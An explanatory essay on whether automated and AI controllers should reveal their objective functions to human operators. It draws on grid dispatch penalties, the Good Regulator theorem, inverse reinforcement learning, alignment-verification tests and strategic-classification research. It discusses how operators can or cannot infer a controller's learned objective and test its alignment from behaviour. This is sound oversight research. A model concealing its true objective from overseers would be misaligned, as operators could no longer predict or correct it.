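# Should an AI controller show its objective functions to its human operators?

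## What an objective function is, and what it means to disclose one

A controller is a device or program that regulates a process. It takes a measurement, picks an action, carries it out and measures again, in a cycle called a control loop. Many controllers use an objective function, a rule that scores outcomes, to pick the action with the best expected score. Designers use objective functions in systems ranging from heating units to power grids. The larger systems usually have a human operator, who supervises them while they run and can override them. Whether operators should see the objective function depends a good deal on which of several things the phrase refers to.

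### From a thermostat to a power grid

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly uses the example of an office thermostat with a target of 20 °C and a tolerance of 2 °C either way. The thermostat reads the temperature and turns on the heating or cooling when the room leaves that range. People can understand this without a formula, but the objective can be written as a score that is zero inside the range and falls by one point for every degree outside it. The operator is whoever turns the dial, and the dial shows almost everything about the objective.

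Now suppose that the building's owner also wants to save money. The hourly score becomes

score = −(energy cost in dollars) − *w* × (degrees outside the band)

where *w* is a weight, the number that fixes how much one goal counts against another. With *w* at 50, the controller will spend up to $50 an hour to remove one degree of discomfort. With *w* at 2, it lets the room go cold on any evening when heat is expensive. The dial reads 20 °C in both cases. The owner might also add a constraint, which is a limit that the controller must respect whatever the score, such as never letting the temperature fall below 5 °C, so that the pipes do not freeze.

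A grid controller makes the same trade, cost against reliability, with far more terms. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs a dispatch engine, software that works out how much each power station should generate. The engine's objective, according to AEMO's *Dispatch information*, is to maximise the value of trade subject to constraints. Sometimes the constraints conflict and no plan satisfies them all. The software would then fail to produce any answer, so AEMO puts a price on breaking each constraint and lets the engine break the cheapest. AEMO's *Constraint Relaxation Procedure* (2017) describes this as a search for the next-best solution. The prices themselves come from AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024), with this formula:

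cost of a violation = penalty factor × market price cap × megawatts of violation

The market price cap is the maximum price of electricity. AEMO sets nearly all the penalties above that cap, so that the engine uses every available megawatt, however expensive, before it breaks a constraint.

With a cap of $10,000 per megawatt-hour (a round number, for illustration), the penalty for exceeding a network limit that protects equipment by 10 megawatts is 360 × 10,000 × 10, or $36 million. The penalty for forcing a generator to change its output 10 megawatts faster than it can is $115.5 million, because the factor there is 1,155. Nobody pays these penalties; the engine uses them only to rank its options. But AEMO makes real decisions when it sets the ranking. It places the network limit above the balance of supply and demand in a region, so the engine will plan to cut off customers before it plans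 to exceed the limit. Someone who knew only that the engine maximises the value of trade could not guess this.

Readers also have to consider the weights together, because penalties add up. When the security of the grid is at stake, AEMO can order a power station to run at a certain level, and the engine treats that order as a constraint with a factor of 755. The station's own fixed-output instruction has a factor of 380 and its declared maximum has a factor of 370, for a total of 750. AEMO states that the factor on its orders must, among other conditions, exceed this total. If the factor were 700, the engine could violate the human order to satisfy the station's two limits.

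In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program improves by trial and error, researchers call the scoring rule a reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as the immediate reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*, written R(*s*, *a*, *s′*). He distinguishes it from the utility U(*s*), the reward an agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. In backgammon, the reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192. That rule is simple, but the utility of a mid-game position depends on every dice roll still to come. An operator could therefore know the reward function exactly and still have little idea what the program will do next.

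### Two control loops

The thermostat's loop with the room sits inside a second loop, in which an operator watches what the controller is doing, decides whether that is acceptable, and changes a setting or takes over. Engineers call this supervisory control. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) gives the home thermostat as an early case of a controller that an operator adjusts to keep a quantity within limits, and adds that in such systems the operator can join the inner loop by switching to manual control. On the Australian grid, the operator, AEMO, can also change the objective function itself. It reserves the right to alter its penalty factors when the engine produces unreasonable results in real time.

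Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to "set and get goals", which means choosing attainable goals that would not come about anyway and then achieving them reliably. This definition suits both loops. They set four conditions for being in control.

1. Whoever is in control can set goals, and can reset them when circumstances change.
2. There is a working control loop, made up of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
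3. The system has what cyberneticians call requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this condition, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year.
4. The goals of any subsystems are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole, so that pursuing the one helps to achieve the other.

The paper adds that a control loop can act on a subsystem as well as on the outside world. The controller is such a subsystem for the operator, who has to sense it, decide about it and intervene in it. The paper also adopts a theorem from the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby, that a good decision-maker needs a good model of the thing it manipulates. For the operator, that includes the controller, so the operator needs a mental model of what the controller is trying to do and how it will act. Accident investigators have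 documented many cases in which that model was wrong. The objective function is an obvious part of such a model, but the operator also needs to know what the controller has sensed and what it can do.

This framework comes closest to the question of disclosure in a small kitchen example. A chef's assistant salts the food during preparation, and the chef, unaware of this, salts it again, which ruins the dish. Chin and colleagues call this an articulation failure. Both cooks had reasonable goals, and they would have avoided the clash if each had known the other's. The same argument applies almost directly to a controller and supports showing its goals to its operators.

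Still, according to the same framework, nobody controls everything at once. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company lets the driver decide how to drive the truck. By that reasoning, an operator can be in control of a grid without knowing every one of the dispatch engine's subordinate goals. The framework explains why some knowledge of the controller's goals matters, but not how much is enough.

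### What one might disclose, to whom, and why it is hidden

To disclose an objective function here means to make it available to a named group of people in a form they can use. At least five different things could be disclosed.

The formula shows which quantities enter the score, but by itself it may convey little. The *Dispatch Algorithm Formulation* (2024), a draft procedure for the separate Western Australian electricity market, devotes about one page to the objective function and about fifteen to the constraints, and lists the penalty values in an appendix. Disclosing the weights and constraints is therefore a separate step from disclosing the formula, and usually a more informative one, as the two settings of *w* in the office example show.

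An operator in the middle of a shift may care most about which target the system is pursuing now. In many automated systems, that depends on the mode, a setting that selects the target. A thermostat in "away" mode might hold 15 °C, and a person who believes it is in "home" mode will misread its behavior, even with the full design documents at hand.

The specified objective, including its weights and constraints, is the one that designers wrote down or trained the system on. A trained system also has a learned objective, which is whatever it actually pursues after training. The two may differ, so publishing the specified objective does not reveal the learned one.

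The last candidate is the system's uncertainty about what people want. Russell proposes machines whose only purpose is to realise human values, but which start out unsure what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. The formula of such a machine would be almost empty ("do what the person wants"), so printing it would help nobody. The operator would want to see the machine's current estimate of what the person wants and what it will do on that basis. For example, a household robot might report a 70% chance that its owner wants coffee and a 30% chance that they want tea, along with what it plans to do.

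The most useful form of disclosure depends on who will read it. An operator may have only seconds, and needs something readable at a glance. The system's developers need the exact formula to find faults in it. A regulator needs enough detail to check the system against a rule, possibly months later. The public includes people affected by the controller's decisions and, in an electricity market, companies whose income depends on them. AEMO's list of penalty factors is open to all of these groups and runs to 36 pages, which gives an analyst plenty of detail but is little use to an operator with a line about to overload, unless the relevant ranking also appears on a screen.

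Objectives also stay hidden for different reasons. A company may withhold one to protect a trade secret or to keep outsiders from exploiting it, and disclosure then takes a decision or a legal order. Quite often the objective is in a specification or configuration file, but nobody has put it on the operator's display. The remedy in that case is what designers call automation transparency, which means displaying an automated system's goals, reasoning or expected results to its operator. Sometimes nobody knows the objective, because the system learned it. A legal order or a better display wouldn't help until someone had worked out the objective by examining the system's internals or watching what it does. Relying on what it does raises the problem of identifiability, which is whether behaviour alone is enough to work out an objective function.

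### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) expected bad results when a person and a machine pursue a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it. He wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

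Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, was already considering machines that learn. The simplest game-playing programs of his day scored each move with fixed numerical weights for pieces gained, mobility and so on. Newer ones reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such techniques deprive both designer and operator of an effective understanding of the machine's "real tactical intentions" while an intervention might still prevent harm. He compared the operator's position to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can no longer sense where the body is, and so cannot stand up. Similarly, being able to switch a machine off is of little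 use to an operator who lacks the information to know when to do it.

Russell later took Wiener's warning as his starting point, and complained that AI, economics and control theory all study how to achieve objectives but have little to offer on which objectives to choose. Wiener's remedy, though, was to get the purpose right before starting the machine. Showing the purpose to an operator helps with that only if the operator can recognise a wrong one. Wiener also worried about speed, which disclosure does not address. He thought human criticism of a fast machine might arrive long after it had ceased to matter.

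### The arguments in brief

Supporters of disclosure argue that operators cannot correct a controller toward an intended purpose if they cannot compare that purpose with the controller's objective. An operator who sees the objective can spot a wrong weight before it does damage, predict the next action, and judge when to take over. Supporters also argue that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a machine whose objectives they cannot inspect, and that choices such as whether to protect a power line or keep supplying customers deserve scrutiny from people outside the design team.

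People who oppose disclosure, or want to limit it, point first to gaming, which means using knowledge of an objective function to score well or get paid without serving the function's purpose. They also argue that a long list of weights can overwhelm an operator in an emergency or produce more trust than the controller deserves, and that companies have legitimate secrets. They add that the objective disclosed for a trained system may not be the one the system pursues.

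## Theory: what watching a controller cannot reveal about its objective

Chin and colleagues relied on a theorem from 1970 when they argued that a good decision-maker needs a good model of the thing it manipulates. The theorem proves much less than many writers think. They take it as proof that nobody can control what they do not understand. If it did prove that, the case for disclosure would be nearly complete.

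### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe regulation with three sets of events. *S* is what happens in the system, such as the positions of aircraft near an airport. *R* is what the regulator does, such as the instructions from the control tower. *Z* is the set of outcomes, and each pairing of a system event with a regulator's action fixes one outcome. They count a regulator as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as small as possible:

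H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. For example, suppose the weather outside a building is cold or mild with equal probability, and the heating runs high or low. High heating in cold weather and low heating in mild weather both give 20 °C. Low heating in cold weather gives 12 °C, and high heating in mild weather gives 28 °C. A regulator that runs the heating high in cold weather and low in mild weather always produces 20 °C, so the entropy is zero. A regulator that sets the heating by a fair coin flip produces 20 °C half the time, 12 °C a quarter of the time and 28 °C a quarter of the time, so the entropy is 1.5 bits.

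To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same system event with two different actions, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Any actions that an optimal regulator uses for the same event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them without changing the result. The simplest optimal regulator thus has exactly one action for each system event. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from *S* to *R* a model of the system.

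That result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. "Good" means only that the outcomes hardly vary. The LessWrong post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F (about 177 °C), which is a good regulator by this standard. The "model" can be a lookup table that contains no predictions and no description of how the system works.

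The stronger reading still appears in recent work. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, states the theorem as the claim that a regulator must contain a model, and counts an ordinary thermostat as containing a model of room temperature. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) stays closer to the original theorem and points out that the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, which few real regulators have.

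It isn't clear that the theorem covers the thermostat. Readers of the LessWrong post argued about this, because a thermostat measures the outcome (the room's temperature) and not the disturbance (the weather). Conant and Ashby say their theorem applies to such feedback systems too. But their proof depends on freely adjusting the regulator's response to each system event, which isn't possible with a thermostat that can't sense the weather.

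If the operator is the regulator and the controller is the system, the theorem implies that the simplest operator who keeps outcomes as steady as possible will respond the same way whenever the controller does the same thing. Someone who had memorised which button to press for each alarm would qualify without knowing anything about the controller's objective.

An operator needs to know a controller's goals only when the right response depends on them. Suppose the office controller from the previous section leaves the heating off on a cold evening. If its weight on comfort is $2 per degree, it is working as designed and the operator should raise the weight. If the weight is $50, something has probably broken and the operator should call a technician. An operator who cannot see the weight will respond the same way in both cases, and one of those responses will be wrong. This is a good reason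 to show the weight, but the theorem adds nothing to it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem in a way that bears more directly on objectives. They start with an agent, an environment and a "good set", meaning the states in which things are as they should be, such as a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of states that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as its sensors respond. These beliefs may be trivial, since even a doorstop counts as a good regulator, and its "belief" never changes because it has only one internal state.

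In this version the observer supplies the goal. Virgo and colleagues state that the good set is not a physical property of the system, and that a different observer might attribute different norms to the same machine. A thermostat that holds a room between 20 °C and 22 °C also meets a target of 19 °C to 25 °C, or one of 15 °C to 30 °C. Someone watching it cannot tell from this behavior which target its designers intended.

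### A theorem that lists transparency

*Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (Mick Ashby, 2020) combines Conant and Ashby's theorem with the law of requisite variety and adds seven requirements. Mick Ashby claims in his "ethical regulator theorem" that nine properties are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical. An effective regulator needs six of them: a purpose in the form of clearly ranked goals, truth about the past and present, a variety of possible actions, predictability of their effects, the intelligence to choose among them, and influence on the system. To be ethical as well, it also needs ranked ethical rules, integrity (which includes resistance to tampering) and transparency. Since transparency is not among the first six, an effective regulator must have a purpose but does not have to make it visible to anyone.

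Transparency is on the list, but Mick Ashby means something narrow by it. He requires that people can prove afterwards that the system acted ethically, and a secure audit trail or several independent witnesses would usually be enough for that. This gives an investigator what she needs months later but may give the operator on shift nothing.

His argument is also not a mathematical proof. To show that each property is necessary, he asks the reader to cover it on a diagram with a thumb and consider whether the rest could still be effective or ethical. For sufficiency, he reports that he knows of no system that needs anything else, and promises to add a tenth property if someone finds one, so a counterexample would extend the list rather than refute the claim. The list works better as a design checklist. He assembled it by asking how a malicious person could subvert cash machines, juries, dating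 sites and other systems.

Mick Ashby's claim that transparency is optional for effectiveness is plausible for the controller alone. But the operator is also a regulator, and by Ashby's own list needs truth about the present and predictability of effects. A hidden objective can take away both, so the claim is weaker when the system includes the operator. Ashby also claims that when a customer specifies only an effective system, designers will save money by leaving transparency out. This should be tested, since he offers no data on how often it happens.

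### Many objectives, one behaviour

If nobody shows operators the objective, perhaps they can work it out by watching. In 2000 Russell and his fellow computer scientist Andrew Ng analysed this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function. In a world with finitely many states and actions, a reward function *R* makes a policy π optimal exactly when this holds for every action *a*:

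(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R ≥ 0

Here P<sub>π</sub> and P<sub>a</sub> are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, under the policy and under action *a*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R lists the expected total discounted reward from each state onwards. The condition is that no action leads, on average, to more future reward than the action the policy picks.

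This is a set of inequalities that infinitely many reward functions satisfy. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes all behavior equally good. A reward function that satisfies them also still does so after every reward is doubled and, in many cases, after a substantial change in how much one goal counts against another.

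Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell worked out, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, how an engineer can alter a reward function without altering the best policy in any environment. The technique is called reward shaping, and engineers use it to give a learning program earlier hints. The new reward is

R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

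where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose that Φ is $100 for every megawatt-hour in a battery and γ is 0.9. A controller that charges an empty battery with 10 MWh gets a bonus of 0.9 × $1,000, or $900. When it empties the battery an hour later it loses $1,000, which the discount reduces to $900. The total is zero, the same as if it had never touched the battery. In general, the additions cancel along any path until only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every plan from the same start gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best.

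This also makes disclosure harder. An operator who read R′ might conclude that the controller hoards energy, although it behaves exactly as it would with R. The bonus for a full battery and the later deduction cancel only if the controller plans all the way ahead. A controller that looks only an hour ahead counts the bonus but not the deduction, so shaping would change its behavior.

Everything so far assumes that the agent pursues its reward competently. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, well or badly. An observer sees only the behaviour, which might come from a planner that perfectly maximises a reward R or from one that perfectly minimises the reward −R. It might also come from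 a planner that ignores its reward, in which case the reward could be anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't rule out the silly explanations by preferring simpler ones, because some silly pairs of objective and planner are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. More observations don't help either, since all these pairs predict the same actions. To choose between them, the observer has to assume something about how the agent makes mistakes.

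They were writing about human preferences, but the same problem arises with machines. A grid controller may cut off customers because its weight on reliability is low, or because its software ran out of time before it had considered the reserve plant. Somebody should change the weight in the first case and fix the software in the second. Engineers, unlike psychologists, can usually read the code of a planner that a colleague wrote, but they lose that advantage with a trained neural network, because nobody wrote its planner or its learned objective.

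### A grid controller with an unknown weight

The kind of ambiguity that matters most to an operator is invisible in ordinary conditions and becomes important in an emergency. Consider an invented grid controller that minimises

fuel cost + *w* × unserved energy

where unserved energy is the number of megawatt-hours that customers want and do not get, and *w* is a weight in dollars per megawatt-hour. On a normal day, none of the options open to the controller involves cutting anyone off, so *w* multiplies zero. A controller with a *w* of 1 and a controller with a *w* of a million make identical choices, day after day.

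Then a heat wave leaves the controller with two options. It can start a reserve plant and serve everyone for $60,000, or it can spend $20,000 and leave 20 MWh unserved, which is what 20,000 homes use in an hour if each draws a kilowatt. The scores are $60,000 and $20,000 + 20*w*, so cutting off customers has the lower score whenever *w* is below $2,000.

Suppose the operator assumes that *w* is $10,000. She expects the controller to compare $60,000 with $220,000 and start the reserve plant. In fact *w* is $1,000, so the controller compares $60,000 with $40,000 and leaves the plant off, and 20,000 homes lose power. Her estimate of *w* was ten times too high, but it was consistent with every record from years of normal operation.

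She could have avoided the surprise by reading *w* in the configuration file. With *w* and the costs of the options, she can predict the controller's choice in any future emergency of this type. She needs the whole formula to interpret *w*, because if the designers had doubled both the fuel term and the weight, the file would show 2,000 but the controller would behave in exactly the same way.

If the file is secret, she could run the controller in a simulator and test it on invented cases. Say she knows only that *w* is between $500 and $16,500. In the first test, the controller must either spend an extra $8,500 or leave 1 MWh unserved. It leaves the energy unserved, so *w* is below $8,500. She repeats the test at $4,500 and $2,500 and gets the same answer. She still can't predict what would happen in the heat wave, because *w* could be above or below $2,000. A fourth test, at $1,500, gives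 the same answer again, so *w* is between $500 and $1,500. Ten more tests, each halving the range, would narrow it to less than a dollar.

Finally, she could wait and learn from emergencies as they happen. From the heat wave, she learns only that *w* is below $2,000. The weather and the condition of the power stations determine which emergencies she sees, so ten similar ones could give her the same inequality ten times, and customers would bear the consequences of each.

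Halving works this well because only one number is unknown and the simulated controller behaves like the real one. AEMO's dispatch engine has many penalty factors, and some matter only when several constraints conflict at once, so a tester would have to think of those combinations before testing them.

### Testing for alignment

Brown and colleagues tested whether a controller's behaviour is good enough by the tester's own standards, which is easier than recovering its objective. They compare their method to a driving test, which checks whether people drive safely without trying to establish their wider goals.

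Let R be the human's reward function and π′ the robot's policy. V*<sub>R</sub>(*s*) is the most reward that any policy could expect from state *s* onwards, and V<sup>π′</sup><sub>R</sub>(*s*) is what the robot's policy can expect, with the human's R as the measure in both cases. The robot is ε-value aligned if, in every state,

V*<sub>R</sub>(*s*) − V<sup>π′</sup><sub>R</sub>(*s*) ≤ ε

Alignment is exact when ε is zero. In the heat wave, an operator whose own *w* is $10,000 would put the cost of the controller's choice at $220,000 and that of the better choice at $60,000. The controller's choice is $160,000 worse, so the controller is not aligned with her unless she tolerates a loss that large.

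This definition doesn't require the two objectives to match. If that heat wave is the only kind of emergency that can occur, any *w* above $2,000 gives perfect alignment with an operator who would use $10,000. At exactly $2,000, alignment isn't perfect because the options tie and the controller might pick either.

The test assumes that the robot acts optimally for some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features that the human also uses, such as fuel cost and unserved energy. For each state, the tester compares an action that is best by the human's standards with one that isn't, and calculates the difference in the resulting features. Each difference gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. For the heat wave, the inequality is 20*w* − 40,000 > 0, which gives the same $2,000 threshold as before. A robot whose weights satisfy every inequality is aligned,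 so the tester can check alignment without computing what the robot would do. The number of questions needed depends on what the tester can access.

| What the tester can obtain | How the test works | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | Check them against the inequalities | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | Solve for the weights, then check them | At most *k*, the number of features |
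| Its estimates of long-run value | Work back to the rewards, then to the weights | At most *k*(*d* + 1), where *d* is the largest number of states that can follow one action |
| Its preferences between pairs of trajectories (sequences of states) | Each answer gives one inequality | Grows with the logarithm of the precision wanted |
| Its actions only | Compare each with the human's best action | No finite number gives certainty |

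The last row is an impossibility result. A robot that acts partly at random can answer every question correctly by luck. If it picks a good action 90% of the time, it will pass 20 questions in a row about 12% of the time. A tester who could see the robot's action probabilities could check every state in a small world, but a tester working with a black box sees only sampled actions.

Brown and colleagues tried several shortcuts for verifying black boxes in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. The most accurate one queried the robot along a few especially informative paths and came close to perfect accuracy. Tests that used weights or preferences made no errors. In one gridworld, an island surrounded by water, two preference questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and the other that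 it preferred crossing land to crossing water.

These tests need a human who can write down a reward function, which most people can't do. For a driving simulator, the researchers therefore estimated the human's values from choices between pairs of trajectories. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six questions. A test based on real people's choices in a pilot study was 72% accurate. The pilot was small, but the drop from 100% suggests that stating what the human values may be as hard as examining the machine.

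Their most striking theorem shows that a tester who can build artificial worlds needs only two to verify ε-alignment across every environment with the same states and reward function. The tester first rescales the human's rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In each test world, the robot can either stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst. Suppose the human gives some state a score of 0.6 and the margin of error is 0.05. In one world the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, and an aligned robot should stay put. In the other the chance is 65%, and it should gamble. A robot that does both must score the state between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester sets up such a gamble for every state between the worst and the best. The margin is ε(1 − γ)/2, so it becomes very small when the future counts for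 nearly as much as the present.

The test takes only two queries, but each returns the robot's entire policy, so in a world with a million states the tester examines about two million decisions. The tester also has to know the human's reward for every state and be able to rewrite the laws of the test world at will. The robot has to be perfectly rational and keep the same reward function after the test. The proof covers only robots that pass, so a robot that fails may still be aligned. Its rewards can lie slightly outside the margin without the human losing more than ε.

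### Can tests replace disclosure?

On this basis, a company that wants to keep its objective secret could argue that the operator doesn't need to see the formula if an independent tester can certify the controller. Tests also have an advantage for trained systems, because they show what the system does, whereas the published formula may describe an objective the system never learned.

But most of the tests that work well depend on disclosure. In the first three rows of the table, the tester reads the weights, the rewards or the value estimates, so someone has to disclose them, at least to the tester. Preference questions require less disclosure, but they need a controller that can compare hypothetical trajectories and whose answers match what it would do. A tester who sees only actions, as most operators do, still faces the impossibility result and has only some decent shortcuts. For a trained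 system, someone may also need special tools to extract the weights before anyone can read them.

A certificate also depends on the values of whoever set the test. Suppose a tester with a *w* of $1,500 certifies the grid controller for the heat wave. By that standard the controller chose correctly, since leaving the energy unserved scores $50,000 against $60,000 for the reserve plant. The operator, whose *w* is $10,000, would still be surprised. If a hospital loses its backup generator one afternoon, what counts as good behaviour changes, and she needs to know what the controller will do that evening. She can work that out in a minute if she can see the controller's weight. A certificate from last spring doesn't help, and neither do a few demonstrations unless they happen to include a similar emergency.

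Operators still need to test a controller whose objective is disclosed, because the configuration file may be out of date or the software may not do what its designers intended. But checking a disclosed weight is much less work than finding an unknown one. If the file gives *w* as $10,000, the operator can run two cases in the simulator, one at $9,500 and one at $10,500. A controller that uses the disclosed weight will pay to keep customers connected in the first and leave the energy unserved in the second. The simulated controller in the example, with a *w* of $1,000, would fail at $9,500, and the operator would know before the heat wave that the file was wrong. Two tests are enough however wide the range of possible weights was, while the search by halving takes longer as the range grows. The two artificial worlds work in the same way, since the tester also starts from known numbers and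 only has to check that the robot's are close to them.

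## Theory: when disclosure changes how people and machines behave

In the heat wave example, an operator who reads *w* in the configuration file learns something about the controller without changing it. That assumption is less realistic when the objective also decides what people earn, because they will change their behaviour to suit the formula once they know it. In some theoretical models, the machine's behaviour changes too, because whether it lets a person switch it off depends on what that person knows.

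### Hiding the weights on purpose

The idea that secrecy prevents gaming is old. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites him along with some modern cases, including the *U.S. News* law school rankings. *U.S. News* published the weights behind the rankings, and some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores and created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

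Their model has a payer and a worker with two tasks. Suppose a health service pays a hospital for short waiting times and for low infection rates. One task is easier for the hospital, and only the hospital knows which. Its cost is

½ × (effort on the easier task + λ × effort on the harder task)²

where λ is at least 1. The health service wants both tasks done, so it values the smaller of the two efforts δ times as much as the larger. Pay is a fixed sum plus a weight times each measured result.

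If the health service publishes equal weights, the hospital puts all its effort into the easier task, even when λ is barely above 1. Making the weight on the harder task λ times as high would correct this, but the health service doesn't know which task is harder. It could offer two contracts and let the hospital choose, but a hospital that finds waiting times easy would take the contract that pays extra for them. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear pay rules can get both types of hospital to work on both tasks.

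Their alternative is a coin toss. The health service announces two pay rules, one that favours waiting times and one that favours infections, and does not reveal which applies until the hospital has done the work. A hospital that dislikes risk will insure itself by working on both. In the simplest version, each rule pays for one task and ignores the other, and the gap between the two efforts is

ln λ / (*r*β)

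where *r* measures the hospital's dislike of risk and β is the weight on the task that counts. With λ = 1.2, *r* = 4 and β = 1, the hospital puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. A published rule with equal weights that cost the hospital the same effort would produce 0.45 and 0. If δ is 2, the coin toss raises the value of the work to the health service from 0.15 to 0.20.

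The health service has to pay the hospital for bearing the extra risk, so the coin toss isn't always worth it. Publishing is better if the health service already knows which task is easier, if it doesn't care much about balance, or if the hospital isn't risk-averse enough to hedge. The coin toss does best when the hospital only slightly prefers one task, or when luck has little effect on the measured results. Ederer and colleagues concede that a complicated, nonlinear published rule could match the coin toss at a lower cost. They exclude such rules because people would struggle to describe or understand them.

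Little is secret in this model, since the hospital knows both formulas and the odds. The model therefore gives little support to a company that wants to hide a controller's whole objective.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when a firm hides its rule completely and people try to guess it. Their firm is a bank that approves or refuses loans. It expects applicants to make themselves look better on paper, and chooses a rule *f* that allows for this. Applicants who can't see *f* look at what happened to their friends and respond to an estimate, f̂. The price of opacity is

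err(*f*, f̂) − err(*f*, *f*)

or the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

Suppose applicants are creditworthy if their true score is at least 50, and anyone can add up to 10 points with cosmetic changes such as opening another credit card. The bank allows for this by setting its threshold at 60. If it publishes the threshold, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. If it keeps the threshold secret and applicants guess 59, those with scores from 50 to 59 raise them to 59 and stop. The bank then refuses every creditworthy applicant with a true score below 60, so a one-point error in the guess affects people across a ten-point range. A guess of 61 does much less harm, because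 the only creditworthy applicants who give up are those with true scores between 50 and 51.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases the bank's error rate whenever the share of people whose decisions it changes is more than twice the error rate under disclosure. Secrecy can correct at most the mistakes the bank would have made under disclosure, so most of the changed decisions must be new mistakes.

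They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. When applicants had seen only a few past decisions, secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The drop was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than any real applicant would see. Secrecy did the most harm to people with few connections, who had less to base a guess on.

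In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) found a broad set of conditions in which a firm gains by publishing its algorithm, partly because users then invest in things the firm wants. The users were not always better off. Earlier, in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) had assumed that publishing leaves the designer worse off, and measured the loss as a ratio.

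More recent work has weakened the case for complete secrecy. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, considered a decision-maker who keeps revising a rule and reveals only the old versions. People respond to an average of these, in which each version counts γ times as much as the one after it. In some settings, hiding the current rule multiplied the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In others, the multiplier was the number of different profiles that people could disguise as the same one. With a typical sequence of applicants, hiding the rule might do much less damage.

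Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, studied partial disclosure. The designer publishes a set of possible rules, for instance by giving a range for each weight. The set must include the real rule, and a regulator limits its size. Cautious users change their behaviour only if the change would satisfy every rule in the set. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that accuracy is generally highest somewhere between full disclosure and full secrecy. But for any given rule, a larger set can increase, and never reduces, the effort qualified people need to be sure of passing.

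These results conflict less than they seem to. The health service with the coin knows exactly what the hospital doesn't know, so it can predict the hospital's response. Ghalme's bank doesn't know what its applicants believe, and it designed its rule for people who know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that if the bank could predict the applicants' guesses, it could learn a good rule for them. Secrecy is therefore most useful to a designer who can predict how people will behave without the information, and few designers of controllers have tested whether they can do this for their operators.

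### Would an operator game the controller?

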